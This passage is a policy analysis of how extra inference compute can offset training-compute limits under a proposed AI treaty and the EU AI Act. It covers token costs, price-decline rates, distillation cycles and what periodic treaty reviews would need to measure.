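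How well extra inference substitutes for training also varies by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens as gpt-oss-20b did, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Larger models generally had the advantage on harder tests, so extra inference is probably a poorer substitute for training on the tasks that matter most for a treaty. This comparison covers only two models, with two reasoning settings each.

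Too little public data exists to show whether the exchange rate is changing over time. The analysis also leaves out the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range, which is making repeated attempts, then checking and filtering the results. The analysis is therefore only weak evidence that inference can't take a small model much further on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

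### How long until people can afford the extra inference?

Suppose Heron's developer used 10²⁵ operations to train it, and a treaty then bans new models above 10²⁴. A new model within the limit would need 25 billion tokens for an attempt that takes Heron a billion. At Heron's price per token, that costs $250,000 instead of $10,000. (A smaller model's tokens would probably be cheaper, which would narrow the gap.)

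The smaller model's attempt will cost $10,000 once prices have fallen 25-fold, which takes ln(25)/ln(*r*) years. The table also shows how long prices would take to fall by the factor of 14 from the published token counts, and by enough to offset the millionfold increase that repeated attempts might need.

| What makes inference cheaper | *r* | 14-fold | 25-fold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
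| Everything, including new models | 10 | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 6 years |
| Better methods, including new models | 3 | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 13 years |
| Better chips only | 1.49 | 6.6 years | 8.1 years | 35 years |

The fast rates overstate the effect of falling prices under a strict training limit, because they include savings from newly trained models that the limit would restrain. GPT-5.2, for example, could use fewer tokens than o4-mini only because OpenAI had trained a new model. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, that the cost of a given score on Artificial Analysis's index falls 73-fold a year, has the same problem because it follows the cheapest new model at each level. At that rate, the 25-fold gap would close in nine months. The estimate is also very unstable, since other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

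Under this treaty, costs could fall even more slowly than the rate for chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. They would also let the treaty's governing council cap yearly chip production, which could create a shortage.

Other savings would continue. Better serving software and agent tools could keep making existing models cheaper to use, because the list of restricted research does not mention serving software and the treaty's definition of AI development methods excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Developers could also distill small models without approval if the training took less than 10²² operations. For the first few years *r* might be well above 1.49, then fall as engineers ran out of easy improvements.

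The EU AI Act allows new models of any size if developers meet its requirements, so the fast rates describe its situation better. Its threshold also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about two years a developer could match the capability of today's 10²⁵-operation model using 10²⁴ operations, without extra inference. This threefold rate can't simply be combined with *r* = 10, because cheap new models already reflect much of the same progress.

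A state agency could pay $250,000 for an attempt today, so for a few important tasks it wouldn't have to wait for prices to fall. Suppose a company offering the same skill to millions of customers uses 10²⁵ operations to train its model and another 10²⁵ to serve them. If a limit forced it to train with 10²⁴ and then use 25 times as much computation on every request, its total computation would rise more than twelvefold. A training limit therefore hinders a mass-market service much more than a government or a gang that needs one result.

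### When inference produces training data

Cheap inference can also help developers make better models by distillation. If a student model learns to directly give answers as good as those its teacher model reaches by reasoning at length, the student can become the next teacher. Repeating this cycle could produce large gains without much more training computation.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched thousands of possible continuations to choose its moves, then trained itself to predict the results of that search. After 40 days, it was far stronger than any human when it used search, and it played at a professional level without it.

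Ord is unsure whether this would work as well for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no company was known to have done it successfully. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers increasingly overtrain small models, which makes the cycle cheaper, but the data can't show whether any developer is running it.

The treaty counts self-play as training, but its definition doesn't clearly cover inference used beforehand to write training text. A developer might therefore use a great deal of inference to produce excellent data, then train on it with fewer than 10²² operations and not have to report the run. The treaty's research restrictions might still forbid this, but inspectors would have to discover it. Ord argues that such inference counts toward the EU AI Act's threshold, but oversight begins only when the company puts the model on the EU market.

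Inspectors may also find it harder to tell training from inference. One method Scher and colleagues propose is to connect chips with network links that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training with 2025 methods. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges of parameters between devices, so it is better suited to scattered chips.

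### What a periodic review would have to measure

Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. If inference costs fall threefold a year (*r* = 3), they fall 27-fold between conferences, which slightly more than offsets the cost of the extra inference needed to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The treaty's technical body could change the limits sooner, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its director could make urgent changes that last 30 days. The body could also test models trained within the limits and track new ways to get more capability from old models.

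Those tests should use several inference budgets, including very large ones, on the kinds of work the treaty is meant to prevent. They should cover new models just below the training limit and the best existing models. The results would show where performance levels off and how much inference it takes to match a tenfold increase in training on those tasks. Reviewers should count computation as well as tokens, and include repeated attempts with automatic checking.

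Reviewers would also need to know how much cheaper it had become to run a fixed set of existing models, based on actual chip rents and the best serving software. They should separately measure how much training computation it now takes to reach a fixed capability, and how much inference developers use to produce training data.

If people can afford *k* times as much inference as at the last review, and the factor of 25 still holds, the training limit must be divided by *k*^(1/1.4) to keep the same capability out of reach. After three years of better chips alone, *k* is 3.3, and a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³. At *r* = 3, it would have to fall to about 10²³. Any improvement in training methods would require a further cut.

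A lower training limit would not affect models that people already have. If a review found that one of these had become dangerous at an affordable budget, governments would have to control inference itself, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a technically capable state running the model itself.

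For ordinary regulation, Ord suggests keeping a high training threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use large amounts of inference. This would cover more of the relevant models but make the rule harder to apply. Regulators could also set thresholds by capability and test models with a large inference budget. Ord says the EU AI Act already allows this, because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but that California would have to change its law.
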